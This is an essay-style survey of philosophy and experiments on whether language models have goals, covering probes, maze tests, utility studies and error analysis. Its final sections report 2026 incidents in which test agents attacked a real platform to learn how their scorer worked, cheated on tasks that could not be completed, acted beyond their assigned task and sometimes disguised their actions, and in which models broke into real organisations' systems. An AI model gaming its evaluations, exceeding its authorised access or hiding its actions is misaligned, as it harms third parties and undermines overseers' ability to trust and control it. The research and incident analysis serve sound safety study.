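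Goldstein and Levinstein worry most about instability. A small change in the wording of a request can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one end by various means. They suggest in reply that each session may be a separate agent with its own desires, or that a stable desire, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind all the answers. If the second suggestion is right, inconsistent answers are evidence that the model is lying rather than that it has no beliefs.

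The second reply could explain too much. If a model praises a poem to one user and criticises it to another, we can always say that it expected each answer to please the user who received it. This explanation is useful only if we can predict what would please each user, and then check cases in which pleasing the user and doing the task well require different answers.

### What the best explanation attributes

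In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who accepts interpretationism, Dennett's view of beliefs and desires, already has a case for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to language models. They judge an explanation by how accurate it is, how many independently specifiable situations it covers and how easily we can derive predictions from it. An apple's supposed desire to fall covers too few such situations to pass the second test. "She wants coffee" passes because it predicts that she will stop after several cups and may want more tomorrow.

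If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what Lu is like, it may reply that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation of this answer would involve the training data and billions of weights, and nobody could use it to predict the next answer. We can explain the answer much more easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and that it has some general beliefs about such people.

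This example is much better evidence of beliefs than of desires. Lederman and Mahowald's other main argument comes closer to desire because it concerns intentions. A user asks for a story that gives a historical figure a new name, and the model calls Robespierre "Marion Starlight". Nobody in the training data used that name for Robespierre, yet it seems to refer to him. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for somebody. So either the model has such an intention, we need a new theory of names, or the name refers to nobody.

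In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) also hold that meaning requires intentions but draw the opposite conclusion. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that a language model has no suitable intention, so the same sentence from a model means neither.

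One of their reasons is that a model gives "bat" the same numerical code whichever kind of bat a text is about, but this is true only of the initial code. As Millière and Buckner explain, each later layer adjusts the code to fit the surrounding words, so the internal state for "bat" can differ between a text about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens, so any intentions the models have must be intentions to predict tokens. This argument appears to repeat the redescription fallacy.

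Their argument about randomness is stronger. A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it may give a true answer on one run and a false one on the next. Sita might choose freely between "sofa" and "couch", but both words express the same thought. The model's changing answers are another case of the instability problem, and they are evidence against any fixed intention behind the answers. But this conclusion is about the intention to mean something. A mouse can want cheese without meaning anything by its squeaks, and an agent might want a program to work even if its sentences about the program had no literal meaning.

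Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start instead from ordinary descriptions of what language models do. According to Millière and Buckner, they argue that we reliably recognise when somebody answers a question, that language models answer questions, and that answering makes sense only together with beliefs and intentions. A sceptic can reply that the dispute is about whether a model really answers or only produces text that looks like an answer.

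For List, Dennett's test provides evidence of agency but doesn't define it. If we have to treat a system as an agent to explain what it does, that suggests it is one, but doesn't make it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive, but doesn't give them the ability. List can therefore say that a machine like Block's would give misleading evidence of agency. List defines a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of possible states. A language model could have such states even if we could describe its algorithm completely, just as a laptop can run a spreadsheet even though we can describe its electrical activity.

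### Frankish's chat game

The philosopher Keith Frankish accepts Dennett's approach but finds far more belief than desire in language models. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT said that the novelist Balzac married in Berdychiv, that he wasn't in Rome that day, and that an admirer who wanted to see the town where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks we could predict these answers only by attributing to the model a belief that Balzac married there. By the same reasoning, it has millions of other beliefs.

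Beliefs alone don't give anyone a reason to speak. People say things because they want to inform, warn or comfort someone. Dennett's method is to attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, but Frankish argues that a language model has no needs. It doesn't have to keep itself alive, reproduce or win anyone's cooperation. So even if a language model has many beliefs, it seems to have no reason to express them.

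Frankish attributes a single desire to language models, the desire to play the "chat game". A player must give informative, true, relevant and clear replies, unless instructions change the rules, for example by asking for fiction or verse. Similarly, we can predict what a chess computer will do by supposing that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it enjoys winning. Frankish calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means related to wanting.

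The link between needs and desires seems too tight. Hobbes wanted to square the circle, but he didn't need to. Frankish could say that human curiosity grew out of our ancestors' needs, but then a model's history might ground desires in a similar way. Post-training favoured helpful replies, much as evolution favoured sociable animals, and a historical account of goals could use either fact.

The chat game may also be defined too broadly. If an instruction can add "repair this program" to the rules, we can't use the desire to play to predict anything about the program until we know the instruction. Once we know it, our predictions rest mostly on the goal of repairing the program.

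Frankish accepts that people have richer desires because what they say is connected to many other things they do. The systems Frankish discusses only produced text. An agent that edits files, runs the tests and then reports that a fault remains both talks and acts. By Frankish's standard, there is more reason to say that this agent wants the program to work and is informing the user about it than there is for a system that only produces text.

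### The network, the character and the conversation

"What does the model want?" is hard to answer partly because "the model" can refer to the trained network, the character that appears in its replies, or one running conversation.

If the network is what has wants, its wants are strange, because the same weights can produce thousands of conversations at once, with arguments for a tax in one and against it in another. Frankish rules out the abstract model shared by all the copies as the thing that wants, because abstract things don't cause anything, and provisionally chooses a physical copy on a server. But a company could move a conversation to another server halfway through without changing what comes next. Frankish also considers the short-lived activity of a single chat, which avoids this problem if we allow one chat to run on more than one machine.

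Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply to the problem of instability also treats each conversation as a separate agent. An instance playing chess has the goal of beating its opponent, while another may have the goal of writing a sonnet. This explains how goals can differ so much between conversations while each stays stable enough for us to predict the instance's next move. It doesn't explain the features that conversations share, such as a polite manner or a refusal to give certain kinds of help. To explain those, we have to look at the network and its training.

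Another problem is that models can play characters, and what a character wants may not be what the model wants. Most models play a helpful and honest assistant by default, but a user can ask for a pirate instead. An actor playing Macbeth wants to give a good performance, not to kill the king. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often use fictional scenarios to get models to deceive. It is then unclear whether a model is trying to deceive anyone or is following an instruction to play a deceiver.

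We can tell whether an actor shares his character's desires by watching what he does after the play. A language model may have no behavior outside its roles to compare with its performance. If a model playing a pirate has access to a bank account and transfers money out of it, calling this role play doesn't explain why the money went where it did. We also need to know the goal that guided the transfer, which may be just what the pirate supposedly wanted. Perhaps the character is best understood as a pattern of beliefs and desires, and the conversation as the thing that has them while it lasts.

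Some systems last longer than a conversation, such as the language agents discussed in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which combine a language model with a memory written in ordinary sentences. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. These agents consider their goals when deciding whether to pay attention to something new. If the goal and memories are stored in a file, developers could replace the network with a newer one and the agent might go on planning the same party. The best candidate for what wants the party is therefore the whole system, made up of the network, the memory and the program that connects them. This fits List's view that agency belongs to the whole system rather than the computer that runs it, just as it belongs to a person rather than her brain.

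When we attribute a goal to an agent, we should count as part of the agent whatever keeps the goal in place and makes the behaviour depend on it. This may differ between systems, from a few pages of conversation to years of stored notes.

### A model that will pursue anything

A base model is a good illustration of Chesterton's remark that will is particular, though the illustration proves nothing about neural networks. If a prompt begins a landlord's letter demanding rent, the model continues the demand, and if the prompt begins the tenant's reply, the model writes a plea for more time. Each time it produces the words of somebody with a definite goal, but before it is given either prompt it favours neither side. We might call this a will without an object, a capacity for many wills, or no will at all.

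Suppose a model can press a red or a blue button. Half its prompts call for red and half for blue, and it presses the right colour 9 times in 10. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, it scores 0 for the goal of pressing red, because assuming it wants red predicts its choices no better than guessing. It scores about 0.37 nats for the goal of pressing the colour the prompt calls for, the same as the mouse that reaches the cheese 9 times in 10.

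Under both descriptions, any will the model has would have an object. While the model is responding to a prompt, the object could be a colour. Across all its prompts, the object could be to match the prompt, which rules out one of the two buttons each time. Before a prompt arrives, the model has the capacity to want either red or blue but wants neither. That capacity isn't a vague sort of wanting, just as a navigation system without a destination isn't trying to get anywhere.

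Whether a base model wants to match its prompts depends on which account of goals we accept. An interpretationist may say that it does if attributing this want is the best way to predict its behaviour. On Butlin's historical account, it doesn't. Frankish thinks that interpreting a model as having the goal of predicting the next word may be possible but is nearly useless. To predict which town the model will name when asked where Balzac married, we would also have to attribute to it very detailed beliefs about sequences of words.

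Post-training makes a model less accommodating. If the model refuses to help with a poisoning however a user words the request, it favours some outcomes over others across many prompts, as Chesterton's condition requires. But that condition isn't sufficient. Smith and colleagues note that some models may reason carefully before refusing, while others may have learned only to react to certain cues. A model that refused to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program would look more like one that only reacts to cues.

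### Looking inside and watching from outside

David Chalmers proposes identifying a model's attitudes from its internal states, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. Millière and Buckner describe the aim as finding "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble beliefs and desires but may lack some features of the human versions. Researchers could learn something useful from these states without first deciding whether models have minds like ours. Goldstein and Levinstein are also hopeful about internal evidence, because researchers can examine every part of a language model, which they can't do with a brain.

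Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that this access is less useful than it seems. Researchers usually list what a belief or desire does, look for an internal state that does those things, and conclude that this state is the belief or desire. But different attitudes can do many of the same things. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. A probe, a simple program trained to read some feature from a network's activity, might respond in the same way to acceptance and belief. To tell them apart, we have to see whether the lawyer's attitude changes with the evidence or with the practical situation.

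Probes can also pick up the wrong feature. Millière and Buckner report that probes trained to tell true statements from false ones did worse than chance on negations of their training statements. The probes had apparently learned a feature that only correlated with truth in the original examples.

Friedman and Duede want researchers to find out how a language model behaves in many different settings before asking how its parts produce that behaviour. They would vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where critics doubted that anybody studying only an ostrich feather would discover that flight exists.

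They seem right that we need behaviour to work out what an internal state is for. Even when we test a self-driving car by changing its stored destination, we have to see where the car goes. But behaviour isn't enough either, as Block's machine shows. Their criticism applies most strongly to probes used alone. Millière and Buckner also require that altering an internal state change what the model does in a way that fits the state's supposed content, so their method already includes behaviour. Researchers can still go wrong if they test such a change on only a few kinds of prompt.

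Another difficulty is that we usually have to work out a model's beliefs and desires together. Smith and colleagues point out that we can often make a good guess at an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. With animals, we can start from familiar drives such as feeding and fleeing, and infer beliefs from behavior. With language models, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals, so attributing either is "very underdetermined". Levine's pizza drone had the same problem, but we could at least inspect the map.

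Suppose a model tells a user that a program works when it fails its tests. The model may want to tell the truth but wrongly believe that the program works. It may know about the failure and want the user's approval. Or it may have taken the exchange for a story in which the program works. An experimenter could show the model the failed test and see whether it corrects itself. But Smith and colleagues warn that changing the context can change what a model believes or prompt it to start playing a role, so a different answer may not show why the model gave the first one.

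Some of this uncertainty may be permanent, for people as well as machines. Smith and colleagues point out that someone who says their forgotten keycard is at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, just as Dennett's customer had no particular number of beans in mind.

We have more evidence of what a model believes and wants when it acts than when it only talks. In a plain conversation, talking is all it does, so we can't compare what it says with what it does. If a coding agent reports that all the tests pass and then spends the next hour repairing the part that failed, the repairs are better evidence of what it believes than the report. They also suggest that it wants the program to work, unless it would have deleted the tests just as readily.

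## Experiments on goal pursuit in language models

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave mazes to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with 20 billion weights that anyone can download. The model received each maze as text, with a symbol for every square, and moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. The experiment tests two accounts of goals at once, by checking whether the model steers towards an end state and whether something inside it represents that end state and the way there.

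### A model in a maze

The grids ranged from 7 to 15 squares across and from open floor to dense mazes. A move counted as correct if it lay on a shortest route. On average, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were correct in the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent in the largest. It made no mistakes on open floor, but only 66.6 per cent of its moves were correct in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence of steering, since the model headed for the goal from many starting points, however the maze was oriented. Its mistakes in hard mazes are weak evidence that it lacked the goal, because people who badly want to get out of a maze also take wrong turns.

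Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. A second kind of grid had a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. A third kind had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4 per cent against 75.5 per cent).

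Langosco and colleagues' chest-opening agent also collected useless keys, after training in which keys were always worth having. Arghal and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS-20B learned a similar association in training, perhaps from games in which finding a key means progress. But the model need not want keys. It may have believed that the key would be useful, because its instructions explained what keys and doors were. Telling it that the maze has no door would help to separate the two explanations. The figure of 75 per cent is also less striking than it sounds, because fewer than 3 per cent of the model's moves in these grids were non-optimal, and a random wrong move will often end up nearer the key.

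The researchers trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. Just before the model began to reason about its move, the best probes identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly. They located the goal and the model's position fairly well, though they tended to mark several neighbouring squares along with the right one. Even in the largest grids, their best guess was less than two squares off on average. They were much worse at finding walls.

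This blurred map might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map that the probes recovered, so the model may have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map when it made them. But in nearly every condition, the real maze predicted the model's moves better than the recovered map did. The recovered map's fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this would help almost any map, because more moves then count as correct.

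After the model had reasoned, the probes' accuracy on the map fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, but a probe's accuracy in predicting its next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Longer plans were easier to read before reasoning, but even then the probe got the first five moves all correct only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat here because routes often continue in one direction for several squares. Once the model has chosen its next move, it may stop keeping track of the rest of the route, as a driver about to turn left may stop thinking about the rest of the journey.

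An inner-state account also requires the map and the plan to affect what the model does, and there is little evidence that they do. In preliminary tests, the researchers altered the model's activity where the probes had read it, one layer at a time, and the moves didn't change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either where the text described the grid or immediately before the answer. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, altering the network's internal record of one square changed which moves it predicted. So GPT-OSS-20B contains information about where the goal is, but nobody has yet shown that it uses the particular map the probes recovered to choose its moves.

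### Using all of one's abilities

A model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by first measuring what a model can do. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

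(actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average of 15 centimetres. Given how well the model measures blocks when that is its only task, it should average 18. If it averages 17, its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

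This measures how hard a system pursues a goal, adjusted for its competence. Unlike MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy measure, it requires a separate estimate of what the system can do. Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, accept that this approach might in theory handle their example of a stone that wants cheese. The formula gives the stone no score, because its best result is the same as its random result and the calculation is 0/0. That seems reasonable, since the stone can't do anything.

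The models worked with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. Every measurement had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height, and the instructions said that repeated measurements would give a better estimate. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but it didn't, and it built a worse pair of towers than it could have.

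Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and also when the researchers measured how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", though still not as well as its abilities allowed, and did worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

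The score measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions. Developers may also have trained the model to keep its answers short and finish promptly, and a model that balances those aims against building an accurate tower will score below 1 even if it pursues its combined goals well. The method also assumes that a model can work out how the parts of a task fit together. The researchers' logs suggest that the models nearly always could, although on some tasks all of them needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The eight models date from early 2025 or before, so the results do not show how goal-directed current models are.

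### What past behaviour can predict

Developers often need to know what a system will do in untested circumstances. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove how much developers can infer from its earlier behaviour. Following Dennett, they treat the system as choosing whatever it believes will bring the highest utility. They also generously assume that observers know what the system is trying to achieve, and that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its choices in the setting where they watched it.

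In a simplified version of their example, a medical system has to choose between two treatments for five equally common kinds of patient. Two of the five kinds have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A cures one of those two, and treatment B cures both. Each treatment also cures one of the three kinds with unhealthy blood pressure. The system prescribes B because it cures three kinds in total, while A cures two.

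Suppose the system has to treat people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. It has never seen how the last three kinds of patient respond in that condition. It may believe that A would cure none of the three and B would cure two, so that overall B cures four kinds of patient and A cures one. Or it may believe that A would cure all three and B none, so that overall A cures four kinds and B cures two. Both beliefs fit everything the system has seen and done, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will choose, even though its goal is known and it has never made a mistake.

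The proof shows when prediction is possible. B's known advantage is one kind of patient in five, or 0.2, but three kinds in five are in a new condition. These could shift the result by 0.6 in either direction, so B's real advantage in the new setting could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, and the system's choice can't be predicted. If only one patient in ten were in a new condition, with the same known advantage, the unknown cases could shift it by at most 0.1, and the system would certainly choose B.

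This limit applies when observers watch a system in only one setting. They can get around it by testing the system on a few of the new patients, or by examining its internal states to find out what it believes. If they also don't know its goal, even more explanations will fit its behavior, as with Levine's pizza drone.

### Preferences that nobody assigned

In the maze and block tasks, the experimenters supplied the goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had asked the models to have. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders so a bias toward the first option would cancel out.

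The researchers then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and took the probability that a model chooses x over y to be

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

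Such a function fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed a cycle like Jack's preferences between boats, whereas random answers would produce cycles in 25 per cent. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option they ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models.

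Forced choices like these can't reveal preferential gaps. The researchers counted more confident answers as a sign of more complete preferences, but an agent that always has to choose may just get into the habit of choosing confidently.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model that would rather protect a wetland than build a museum should also choose the wetland when it is in better condition. The researchers compared 100 such series with 30 fixed alternatives. A comparison passed if the model never became less willing to choose the outcome as the outcome improved. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that passed for six models, with and without time to reason before answering.

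| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

When shown two versions side by side, the models almost always recognised the better one, so they hadn't misunderstood the order. Reasoning helped most of them. Larger models didn't consistently do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini outscored the larger GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning. Scores were lowest for outcomes about religion and personal freedom.

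A single small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure, which is harsh given that most curves rose overall. But the test is lenient about completely flat curves, which pass. A model that always chose the museum, however good the wetland became, would get full marks for coherence on that comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and a notably flat average curve. It may have firm priorities between topics, or it may respond little to differences it can recognise well.

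Other studies also found that the results depend on how researchers ask. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work in which models' values looked consistent under some methods of questioning and much less consistent under others. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various things. If the person would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, she should pay £10 to exchange the second for the first, but no single utility function could reproduce the models' estimates. Because those judgements concern somebody else's preferences, they are evidence of how models reason about wants rather than of what the models want.

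### Whether the preferences motivate anything

A consistent ranking would not amount to a desire if it did not affect what the model did. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested for such an effect in seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

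They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, framed as a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won. For each task, a model wrote two pieces, one to win funding for an outcome it had ranked high and one for an outcome it had ranked low. Other models judged each pair without being told which outcomes had been at stake.

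Pieces written for a favoured outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, since the pieces they wrote when simply told to try hard won 76.8 per cent of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also produced the better piece 61.2 per cent of the time.

In the devaluation test, rats pressed a lever less for a food they had come to dislike, but these models worked equally hard whether or not they ranked the prize highly. If desires are defined by their effects on action, the rankings look more like opinions than desires.

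Other possible explanations are that the models did not believe in the sponsor, or thought that the quality of an essay shouldn't depend on who benefits. But when winning would fund something harmful, their work beat work written with no outcome at stake only 40.5 per cent of the time, so they did not ignore the stakes altogether. They may have wanted to prevent harm, or a trained reaction to harmful subjects may have made their writing worse. Zhou and Ackerman also mention a study in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. So a model's ranking may guide some of its choices without affecting how well it works.

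### Systematic and scattered errors

A system that pursues the wrong goal should keep going wrong in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study led from the AI company Anthropic's fellowship programme, asked whether language models' errors look like that. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose two heating systems are each meant to keep a room at 20 degrees. The first produces 23 degrees one day and 25 the next. Its average is 4 degrees too high, which gives a squared bias of 16, and its variance is 1, so its error-incoherence is about 6 per cent. The second produces 16 degrees and then 24. Its average is exactly right, which gives a bias of 0, and its variance is 16, so its error-incoherence is 100 per cent.

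The researchers gave science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety to several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but that explains only part of the pattern. Among attempts at the same question, longer ones varied more than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate on average.

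On easy questions, errors were less scattered in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the scatter stayed the same or increased with size, though these results were quite noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the scatter, as statistics predicts, but an agent can't use averaging to change an action it has already taken, such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The errors were often scattered in the tasks and 2025 models they tested, so the first half of their argument is well supported. But scattered errors don't show that a system has no goal. A man determined to avoid a party may give a different excuse for each invitation. If we measured only his excuses, we would find a great deal of variance, although he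 wants the same thing throughout. This is what William James called the "fixed end, the varying means." Consistent errors don't show that a system has a goal either, since a badly adjusted bathroom scale also makes consistent errors.

The experiments also used tasks with clear right answers, where the researchers thought the training objective matched what people wanted. The researchers warn that bias may come to dominate when the objective is badly specified, and they recommend more work on that problem. An example of such a case came in the summer of 2026, when many agents in security tests faced tasks that nobody could complete as intended.

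### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited in two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), tries among other things to explain what the agents were trying to achieve.

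METR concluded that the agents' attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tests. The best evidence is that the agents already had a way to produce the right answers. They thought these answers would not be enough, because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Stealing the same answers from elsewhere wouldn't have solved that problem, but learning how the scorer judged answers might have.

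As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were worried about, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. An account of goals that considered only the actual scorer would make much of their effort look pointless. The effort makes sense only if we attribute to them a desire for a passing score and a false belief about how to get one. In the same way, a mouse may search for cheese in a house that has none because it believes there is some.

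METR's evidence came from about 1,300 transcripts, each containing an agent's actions and written reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent one another. In many transcripts, agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned task and gave reasons for joining in anyway. That counts against the suggestion that they simply misunderstood what the task allowed.

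The evidence also fits a goal better than a reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a dog that whines at the door as if it needs to go out, because this has got it into the garden before. If it keeps whining the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a trick and isn't trying to change what the owner believes. The agents, by contrast, changed their methods to suit what they thought the scorer would notice. They looked for ways to alter the target, the records and the scoring itself, all to the same end.

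It is harder to say exactly what that end was. Mistakes in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, so they could pass only by cheating. Their cheating therefore doesn't show that they would have preferred a passing score to an honest solution if both had been available. Some agents did work together to find the intended solutions. Wanting to pass a test also differs from wanting reward for its own sake, and whether trained systems in general want reward in that way remains disputed.

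Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the others. METR notes that agents sometimes took these risks when they believed their own attempts were already spoiled. Those agents had little to lose and might have hoped that the group's research would rescue them. The risk-taking could therefore reflect self-interest, or it could mean that agents cared more about the group's success than their own, which would raise the question of whether the goal belonged to each agent or to the group. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what agents did when they still had a good chance of passing alone.

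There are reasons to be cautious about this evidence. The investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. Their data was missing some of the activity. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised what it was doing, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove confidential material, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where its report notes otherwise. Smith and colleagues think that judging a model's intentions from its written reasoning is sound for the models of 2025 but may not remain so.

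According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. The question about training matters most to a historical account of goals, while the other matters for predicting what the agents will do next. A direct test would be to convince similar agents that the scorer checks only the final answer. If they wanted to know about the scorer only to pass, they should then lose interest in it.

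### Mistaken, reckless or malicious

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. In September the company disclosed a fourth case, which its first search had missed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the first search covered 141,000 transcripts, and a wider one covering 481 million found no further cases.

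These cases differ from the attack on Hugging Face because the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. The most innocent explanation is that they believed what they had been told. If so, they no more wanted to cause harm than someone on a film set who fires a gun after being assured that it is loaded with blanks.

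In its September assessment, Anthropic says that the models ran without the cyber safeguards of its released models, as is standard in such tests. That may help explain why nothing stopped them, but it doesn't explain what they wanted. They may have made a mistake, or, less innocently, they may have seen signs that the systems were real and recklessly carried on because they wanted to finish their tasks. They may also have known that the systems were real and meant to get away with breaking into them.

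If a model had tried to hide what it did, that would be evidence that it knew the systems were real. But the absence of any attempt doesn't show whether a model made an honest mistake or was reckless, since it would have had little reason to hide anything in either case. To tell which, investigators have to find out how the models handled any signs that the systems were real. A model that never noticed the signs made an honest mistake, but if it noticed them and explained them away because it was intent on finishing, its goal was influencing its beliefs. People do this too, as when a driver who is late decides that a traffic light was still amber.

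An experimenter could give a model the same task several times, each time with stronger signs that the target is real. A model that had mistakenly thought the target was simulated should stop once the signs are clear. A model that puts the task first should continue for longer, or find new reasons to think it is in a simulation. Smith and colleagues recommend varying a model's circumstances in this way, although changing the prompt may also change the model's beliefs.

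Anthropic assessed its own models and left out a separate incident that the British government's AI Security Institute had reported. The company has agreed to let METR investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Those transcripts could be especially useful, because a model that usually stops when a target looks real is more likely to have been mistaken in these four cases than one that rarely stops.
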